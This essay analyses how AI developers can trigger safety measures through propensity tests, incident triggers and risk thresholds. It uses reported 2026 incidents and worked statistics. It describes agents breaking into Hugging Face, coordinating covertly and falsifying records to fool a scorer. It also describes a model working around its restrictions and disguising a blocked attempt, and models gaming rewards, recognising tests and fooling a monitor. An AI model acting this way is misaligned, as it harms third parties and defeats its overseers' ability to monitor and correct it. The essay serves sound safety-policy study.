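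The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

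Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from real prompts on which earlier models had failed, were correct in 7 of 13. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The simulation did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that each behaviour would be exactly as common as with the previous model. It was more accurate than the baseline for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 that had changed less. The simulation is therefore useful mainly for behaviours whose rates change between releases.

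The simulation's worst error was large enough to change whether a model met a threshold. The simulation predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards in training that first appeared in GPT-5.1, would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release but exceeded the ceiling afterwards. To allow for errors of this size, a developer with that ceiling would have to require a forecast below about 0.5 per 100,000.

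Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The developer could then set its pass mark at 4 per 100,000 instead of 0.5, so more realistic simulations would make propensity thresholds much more practical.

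A bigger limitation is the range of conversations the method covers. The main study left out business customers, OpenAI's own employees, developers using its API, and its coding product, Codex. A misaligned model has far less opportunity to do harm in a consumer chat than in the company's own codebase. Williams and colleagues had some promising results from simulating the tools used in internal agentic work, but this is harder because the tools depend on the changing state of other systems. Past conversations also can't include situations that have never arisen, such as a model's first day with authority over its own monitoring.

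OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming. Williams and colleagues also got weaker but still informative forecasts from public collections of chats, so an independent body could use such forecasts to check a company's claimed rates without seeing its private data.

### How much a clean test rules out

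Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without misbehaving once. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

If a model has no failures in testing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of test runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, and a model failing at that rate would fail 3,000 times over 10 million uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million clean runs.

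How much this matters depends on the behaviour. A company might tolerate 3,000 small lies in 10 million conversations, but not 3,000 attempts to corrupt the training of its next model, and perhaps not even one. Propensity thresholds therefore work best for behaviour that is fairly common and not very harmful, and worst for the rare, severe behaviour that people usually cite when arguing for them.

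Larger samples can detect rarer misbehaviour, but they can still miss rates that would produce many cases in a widely used model. Williams and colleagues set out to test whether any new kind of misaligned behaviour had appeared in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more, a test ten times as sensitive as one with 10,000 clean runs. With 700 million weekly users, a rate just below this limit could produce about 21,000 cases a week even if each user sent only one message.

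The runs also have to be independent, and test runs often aren't. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer has in effect tested only 100 situations. The upper bound is then closer to 3 in 100, which would allow 300,000 failures over 10 million uses.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model will pass by luck. A model with a true rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 runs cleanly. If the developer changes the model after each failed test and tries again, up to 20 times, the chance of at least one clean result is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20), even if the changes have no effect. A threshold should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report all of them.

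Testers look for the worst situations rather than sampling ordinary ones. If their scenarios made misbehaviour a thousand times as likely as it is in ordinary use, 10,000 clean runs would put the ordinary rate below 3 in 10 million. This is a good reason to test under pressure, but somebody has to justify the factor of a thousand. It may be far too high if the model's worst behaviour depends on something the testers didn't think of.

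### Models that recognise tests

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A bookkeeper who realises that her employer left an envelope of cash on the desk to test her will hand it in whether or not she is honest. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, may likewise behave well only during the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks nobody is watching and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is:

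0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.1%

The measured rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate of 1%, so the model passes under a ceiling of 0.5%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, its measured rate will fall to 0.01%, and the developer will report a tenfold improvement when the model has only become better at spotting tests. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

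In principle, the developer can correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests that the model didn't recognise, but that share is hard to measure. Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9% of xAI's alignment audits, and xAI points out that the model may also have been aware in other audits without saying so. A measured rate of 4% is consistent with a real rate of about 4.4% if the model recognised 9% of the tests, and with a real rate of 40% if it recognised 90%, assuming it behaved well in every test it recognised.

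xAI's frameworks of 2025 acknowledged that a model might change its behaviour in a recognisable test, intentionally or not, but the MASK ceiling made no allowance for it. A developer could at least report measured awareness next to every propensity score, and treat the score as uninformative above some level of awareness. That level would itself be a useful trigger, since it would tell the developer when it could no longer rely on its behavioural tests.

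The most promising reply is to make tests that a model can't tell from real use. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in Deployment Simulation's simulated conversations as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This is to be expected, since everything up to the model's reply comes from a real conversation. But ordinary chats are the easiest to make realistic. A scenario in which a model happens to find the password to its own monitoring system will look contrived however well the testers write it, because such things seldom happen.

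Researchers can also look inside the model for the activity that goes with recognising a test and, if they find it, suppress it to see whether behaviour gets worse. This doesn't depend on the model mentioning its suspicions, so it addresses the gap that xAI describes. A marked increase in misbehaviour would show that the original score understated the model's tendency to misbehave. No increase would be weaker evidence, because the researchers may have found only part of what the model uses to recognise tests, or suppressed it incompletely.

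### Training to the test

Developers train models to score well on these measures, and they should, since the aim is models that don't deceive people. xAI uses a language model to judge the severity of unwanted behaviour in training and lowers the reward accordingly, sometimes in settings designed to provoke the behaviour. But if the training resembles the test, a model may learn to be honest in the kinds of situation that MASK contains, and its measured dishonesty will fall much further than its dishonesty elsewhere.

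Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues dealt with this by testing on situations unlike those in training. A developer can go further by keeping some tests from the people who train the model, or by having an outside body hold them. Even then, repeated use makes a test less reliable. If the developer discards every version that fails the secret test and releases the first that passes, it is selecting models for passing that test, even though nobody has trained on it.

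Rates also change between versions, sometimes abruptly. In xAI's tests, Grok 4 was sycophantic in 7% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 19% when it reasoned before answering, and Grok 4.20 in 4%. The rate rose in Grok 4.1 even though xAI had trained it specifically to be less sycophantic. A developer therefore has to measure again after any substantial training, even if the previous version passed. The same applies after a change to the system prompt, since xAI's honesty instruction improved Grok 4's results substantially.

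This means propensity thresholds take more work to maintain than capability thresholds, though the work is manageable. Automated tests like MASK are easy to repeat. But when an update seems minor, a company may be tempted to skip slower work, such as building realistic scenarios or examining a model's internal activity.

### Alarms and clearances

These objections mostly concern good results, which a seriously misaligned model may have a reason to fake. A well-behaved model has little reason to look misaligned, so a bad result is harder to explain away. This suggests that developers should have to withhold or restrict a model that crosses a propensity threshold, but that a model below the threshold should still have every safeguard its abilities and access call for.

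Some alarms are false. A model may have been playing a role, as xAI concluded about some answers on MASK, or doing what it was told, as in some of the scenarios that Huang and colleagues used. An alarm therefore shouldn't automatically make the developer abandon the model, but the developer should have to find the cause and show that it was harmless before going ahead. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI would have had to examine why the model contradicted its own beliefs so often. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer anything that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited, but it released the model without settling the question.

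One objection to this arrangement is that it gives developers no credit for building a better-behaved model. If good results never count, A and B end up with the same safeguards again, and the developer has less reason to pay for careful measurement. Good results should probably count where the tests can support them. For common and mild behaviour like sycophancy, a developer can collect enough realistic cases to establish the rate, and an error would do limited harm. For attempts to disable monitoring, a clean result should lower the estimated risk a little at most, unless there is good evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests.

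Using a propensity threshold as an alarm also gives the company a reason to run fewer or gentler tests, because a bad result can block a launch, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. xAI partly addressed this by giving outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test for deception and scheming, but its system card doesn't report what they found. A stronger rule would set the minimum amount of testing and the level of pressure in advance, let outsiders run some of the tests, and count a missing result as a failure. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to find a test that worked on the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 before releasing it.

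## Incidents as triggers

Tests of propensity can only find misbehaviour that somebody thought to test for. An incident trigger requires the developer to respond to observed misbehaviour rather than to a test score. The misbehaviour can happen during a test, as long as it goes beyond what the testers set up. For example, a model in a hacking exercise causes an incident if it breaks into another company's servers, but not if it breaks into only the practice server.

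Incidents include actual harm, near misses and warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI did actual harm when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded private code. A near miss is misbehaviour that would have done harm if something hadn't prevented it. The same month, agents planted a doctored file where OpenAI's own systems might have run it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did. A warning sign does no damage but suggests an unwanted tendency. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training in February, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

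A near miss is usually as good evidence of a model's propensity as actual harm, because often only luck or a working safeguard prevented the harm. A warning sign is weaker evidence, since a model that writes to an imaginary reviewer may never do anything worse. But warning signs come earlier and take less work to act on. When Mythos Preview started writing to an imaginary reviewer, Anthropic undid three days of its training and changed the tasks that had caused the habit.

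### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to publish them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions and disguised the attempt after an automated check blocked it.

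OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that examines a whole session, because each step may look acceptable by itself. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access.

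OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had switched off some safeguards to measure how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

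OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause came after an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on September 20 despite restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also became public that month. OpenAI based that decision on internal tests.

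| What happened | What the company paused | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of OpenAI's long-running model, reported July 20 | Internal use of the model | New safeguards perform well when OpenAI replays earlier failures |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI judges each type of work safe under new controls |
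| The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability, reported August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned training run of this kind | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, also "more evidence of alignment" |
| Claude models attack real systems, reported July 30 | Hacking evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Real-time monitoring and better isolation; outside testers adopt new practices; staff review some environments by hand |
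| An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions, September 20 | All other training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models | OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |

(Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from rewards.)

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether it gives a company enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of the conditions above, such as having a monitor in place, are concrete enough to serve as such bars, but "more evidence of alignment" is much vaguer. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, but it had not specified beforehand how much evidence would be enough.

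Outsiders also couldn't follow these decisions as they happened. In August, Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic disclosed its own training pauses on August 31, after most of the affected training had resumed.

### Whether a written threshold fired

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. This threshold concerns capability, so the requirement would have applied even if no OpenAI model had ever misbehaved. Astra was not one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

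OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the August 7 finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Some measures clearly followed from only one of them. OpenAI restricted code execution in its research clusters immediately after the incident, before it had announced anything about Astra. The requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and not only its training and evaluation, followed from the August 7 finding. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest run to both events, so outsiders cannot tell whether the incident alone would have led to them.

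Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cites a written threshold that required the pauses after their incidents. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The companies seem to have decided case by case that the incidents were serious enough to pause. The lack of a written trigger didn't prevent them from doing so, at considerable cost. But if they had carried on, outsiders could not have pointed to a previously published rule that required them to stop.

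OpenAI has since adopted a rule that comes close to an incident trigger. When its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI, staff carry out the pause, although Fortune (2026) describes it as automatic. In August the company was still building a way to end evaluations if nobody responded. Anthropic's equivalent for evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person.

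These rules apply to one run at a time and don't specify how many such alerts, or how serious a violation, should stop a company from training or using a model altogether. OpenAI says it is developing triggers that would match responses to the severity of behaviours such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. For training, it plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run and correcting it before the next run.

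### What an incident reveals about a model

Anthropic's audits before release had not detected how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was. Anthropic explains in its later assessment that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The incidents revealed a dangerous situation that the testers hadn't imagined and that even a large number of existing tests would have missed.

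An incident doesn't show how often a model would behave the same way again. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs in which Claude had attacked real systems, or roughly 1 in 24,000. But when Anthropic rebuilt the main features of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate in the transcripts is low mainly because the situation was rare, so the simulation rate is a better guide to what would happen if a company created the same situation again.

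Anthropic ran the same simulation on its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and both were willing to take severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result predicts for real systems.

Models involved in similar incidents can also have different propensities. Anthropic restarted the original runs from various points and changed the evidence that the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same as signs that the situation was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original run when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so the original result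 may have been luck.

A single run is therefore a poor guide to propensity, whether the model behaved well or badly in it. After a serious incident, a developer should have to rebuild the situation, measure how often the model misbehaves in it, and run the same test on its other models before resuming. This would measure the rate of misbehaviour in a realistic situation. OpenAI reports that improving its long-running model on evaluations derived from real failures led to safer behaviour in use.

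### Harm in pursuit of an assigned task

The Hugging Face agents seem to have had a mundane purpose. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer of their hacking exercise worked, so that they could get it to accept cheating. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercise's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

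One could argue that this incident shouldn't trigger safeguards against misalignment. People gave the agents the goal of passing the exercise, and the agents pursued it too zealously in a badly designed setting. They showed no sign of wanting power or working against humanity. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise systems in this exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for its products.

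A model can be misaligned without having an ambitious goal of its own. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. OpenAI calls this behaviour misaligned. Anthropic says the same of its own incidents, even though its models kept trying to solve the exercises it had given them.

The assigned task doesn't fully explain what the Hugging Face agents did either. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information that would help the others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this.

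It makes more sense to base a trigger on what the model did than on why it did it. If a bookkeeper broke into a supplier's office to make her accounts balance, her employer would take away her keys before working out whether she had meant to steal. Motives also take time to establish, and first impressions can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly said that it believed it was in a simulation. In September, after a closer reading of the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said. A trigger that depended on motive might not have fired in July.

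The motive matters more for deciding what to do next. If a model learned to cheat from flawed training tasks, the developer can repair the tasks. If the model was instead trying to hide its aims from people, repairing the tasks would not be enough, and the developer would also have to question the model's earlier test results. Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to game its rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

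### Late and hidden incidents

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on July 19 and connected it to the breach a day later. Even a strict rule to stop all training after such an incident would have taken effect a week too late. Anthropic took until August to identify an attack that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made on a real target in January. Its first search had missed the attack.

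These delays are tolerable if the harm is limited and repairable. They are much worse for the outcomes that motivate most concern about misalignment, because a developer that has irreversibly lost control can't respond. An incident trigger is useful against catastrophe only if smaller incidents come first and somebody notices them.

Companies are less likely to notice incidents in places they haven't thought to monitor. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on its largest training runs, not on all the other work in which models used tools. Anthropic tightened its security in the spring but writes that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A company that responds to an incident by protecting only the place where it happened may therefore be unprepared for another incident elsewhere.

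Monitoring can also fail when it is in place. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. When Anthropic showed the monitor everything except that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The incidents that companies find are also a biased sample. Suppose careless models and careful models each account for ten cases of misbehaviour, and the company detects 90% of the careless cases but only 5% of the careful ones. On average it will record nine careless incidents and 0.5 careful ones, so careful misbehaviour will make up about 5% of its records when the true share is half.

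The Hugging Face agents were mostly careless in this sense. They tried to falsify the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed concerned with people. Even so, about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. A model with similar skills that was trying to deceive its overseers would have been considerably harder to catch.

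A deceptively aligned model might cause no incidents until it had a good chance of succeeding, so an incident-free record, like a clean test result, is weak evidence that a model is safe. If companies treated it as sufficient evidence, they would also have less reason to look for incidents. Companies that use incidents as triggers therefore need a duty to search for them. Anthropic eventually did such a search, scanning about 481 million transcripts.

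### Near misses and reporting

A defender of incident triggers can reply that serious incidents often follow smaller ones. If one near miss in 50 leads to harm, a company that records every near miss will have an average of 50 chances to learn something by the time the first harm occurs. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies.

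The history of the Hugging Face attack supports this reply. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents using the board during a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

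OpenAI's planned trigger for unauthorised coordination between agents would have been met in May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. People had seen these signals, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the communication between agents was.

Companies can set a lower threshold for reporting incidents than for stopping work. They could require staff to report any case in which a model crosses a boundary or contacts agents it should be isolated from. Someone with the authority to stop the work would then have to decide whether it could continue, and record the reasons. On June 27, this rule would have required a decision from someone more senior, who might also have known what the other team had seen in May.

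But there can be too many reports to handle. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for staff to read, so Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Using a model as the reviewer makes a low threshold practical, but that model may share the blind spots of the models it reviews. People also make mistakes when there are many reports to review. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

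Acting on warning signs can also be disruptive. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, after problems began to appear faster than it could fix them and it discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. No harm had prompted the freeze. Anthropic suspects that the work prevented worse incidents, although it didn't prevent the ones in July.

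Outside investigators could check whether companies take near misses seriously, if the investigators can see those near misses. OpenAI had Wijk and colleagues concentrate on July 7 to 13, which left out the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI handled the warnings. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

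## Risk thresholds and the difficulty of estimating misalignment risk

Capability scores, permissions, test results and incidents are indirect evidence of how much harm a model is likely to do. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as thresholds in some older industries do. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

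Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite both limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* and argue that AI companies should start experimenting with their own. A limit on harm lets a company compare very different dangers, spend its safety budget where it helps most, and replace one safeguard with a better one. Like other triggers, a limit set in advance also guards against motivated reasoning.

Koessler and her co-authors also give arguments against risk thresholds. Risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate, and a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody also has to decide how much risk a model's benefits justify and how much the cost of safeguards should count. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide this.

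*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024 agreed with 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking, which makes it hard to tell when a model exceeds a risk threshold. They also agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey didn't ask directly whether thresholds are the right tool, which may have implied that they are, though some participants questioned this.

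### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

For now, Koessler and her co-authors mainly want developers to use risk limits indirectly, to set capability thresholds. The developer chooses a limit, works out how a model could cause the harm, and estimates how capable the model could be before the risk exceeded the limit. It then tests each new model for that capability. US nuclear regulators choose safety measures in a similar way. Koessler and her co-authors think the risk limit should inform the capability threshold but not fully determine it.

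Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack, and expects 70 of its users to want to carry one out. Each of those users can then have at most about a 1 in 70,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. No uplift study could measure such a small chance directly. But the developer can divide the attack into steps, such as obtaining materials and growing the pathogen, and study how far novices get at each one with the model's help.

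For misalignment, the same calculation requires an estimate of the chance that the model is misaligned. Suppose the developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If it puts the chance of serious misalignment at 0.1%, it can accept a model capable enough to have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned. If it puts the chance of misalignment at 10%, it can accept only a 0.1% chance. A hundredfold disagreement about propensity therefore leads to an equally large disagreement about how dangerous the model's abilities can be allowed to be. The indirect method makes testing easier, but the developer still has to estimate how likely misalignment is.

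### Why misalignment is especially hard to estimate

Engineers and insurers usually estimate risk from past failures, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe through misalignment. AI hasn't helped anyone cause a pandemic either, though the history of biological weapons gives some idea of how often groups try to make them and where they fail. Cyberattacks are common enough that people can estimate the losses. The closest equivalents for misalignment are incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody knows how many of those to expect for each catastrophe.

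Misalignment is also hidden inside the model. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic defines it as a property of a particular computation that "need not be observable". By this definition, a model that schemes internally is misaligned even if everything it writes looks harmless. A user's intent is hidden too, but the developer only needs to know roughly how many users mean harm, not which ones.

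A misaligned model may also recognise a test and behave well in it. A malicious user cannot influence the results this way, although a model could deliberately fail a biology test if it had a reason to.

Another difficulty is that copies of a model share their faults. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is misaligned, and its developer runs 1,000 copies. Because the copies all have the same weights, there is a 99% chance that none is misaligned and a 1% chance that they all are. If each copy had its own separate 1% chance, about 10 would be misaligned and the other 990 could help to catch them. Flaws in a filter against misuse also affect every copy, but malicious users are scattered among honest ones, and each has to find the flaw or hear about it.

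Experience with old models may not carry over to new ones, because a new training method can change a model's inclinations in ways that no earlier model showed. By contrast, novices face much the same difficulties in a laboratory from year to year, so studying how much one model helps them makes it easier to predict how much the next one will.

Estimating misalignment risk relies heavily on judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. Prominent AI researchers have put the chance that AI causes human extinction anywhere from below 0.1% to above 50%. Those figures concern future systems in general, but there's little reason to expect much closer agreement about a particular model. Experts on biological weapons also disagree, but they can resolve part of their disagreement by running an uplift study.

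### How the uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a developer thinks that each of three chances lies somewhere between 1% and 10%: that its model is seriously misaligned, that a misaligned model would get an opportunity to cause a catastrophe and take it, and that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

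Each factor is uncertain tenfold, so their product is uncertain up to a thousandfold. If we use the British nuclear limits as an illustration, the low estimate is on the edge of broadly acceptable, while the high estimate is ten times the threshold for unacceptable risk.

The full range is a worst case, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out. The usual method of adding the squares of the uncertainties on a logarithmic scale then gives a range of about 54-fold (10^√3), from roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 4,300. This range still includes the 1 in 10,000 limit.

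But the errors are probably not independent. If a model is better at hiding its aims than its developer thinks, the developer will tend to underestimate both the chance that it is misaligned and the chance that the safeguards fail. The true uncertainty is therefore probably closer to a thousandfold than the usual method suggests.

More testing helps less than one might hope. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) have some hidden misalignment. A developer tests them all, and the test gives a false alarm on 10% of the good ones, so 855 of the 950 good models pass. If the test catches 80% of the bad models, 10 bad ones also pass, and the chance that a model with a clean result is bad is:

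10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

If the test catches only 20% of the bad models, 40 of them pass:

40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%

In the first case, a clean result cuts the estimated risk to about a quarter of what it was. In the second, the developer learns almost nothing from the same result. To find out which case it is in, the developer needs models it knows are misaligned. Researchers can train some deliberately, but these may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident and learned to hide it.

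A researcher's starting estimate matters as much as the test. After a clean result on the better test, a researcher who started at 0.5% ends up at about 0.1%, and one who started at 50% ends up at about 18%. Their estimates differed by a factor of 100 before the test, and that factor is no smaller afterwards.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has published what is probably the most detailed estimate of a real model's misalignment risk. It began with a trial run in 2025, for which the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall.

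Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. These include a model holding back effort on safety research, planting flaws in code for a later model to use, corrupting a successor's training data, escaping with its own weights, and undermining decisions in a major government. Zvi notes that the analysis excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic's risk estimate therefore seems to cover less than its own threshold for misalignment, which includes inadvertent sabotage.

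Anthropic then divides misalignment into kinds. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it affects a broad range of situations and should have shown up in training or testing. Or it may be context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

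risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

It gives verbal ratings for most of these instead of numbers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets them out factor by factor:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
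| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Included in the next column | Low | Likely |

Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Its evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave.

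In the example with 1,000 models, this claim means that the test catches most of the bad ones. If it does, then not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims also fail if this one is false. Zvi thinks it is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

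The first general claim in Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, was that models trained by current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic now starts from the claim that the model has a limited ability to hide things. This seems better because testers can measure that ability more directly than they can measure a goal. But the newer claim will stop being true as models improve, whereas a well-founded claim about goals might remain true.

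Anthropic accepts that its models sometimes behave badly, but thinks this is mostly because they try too hard to do well at their tasks. It cautions that a model deliberately holding back effort is inherently hard to detect, and that when it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Those transcripts are some of the most relevant evidence for Anthropic's rating, and on September 9 it wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it still planned to assess them.

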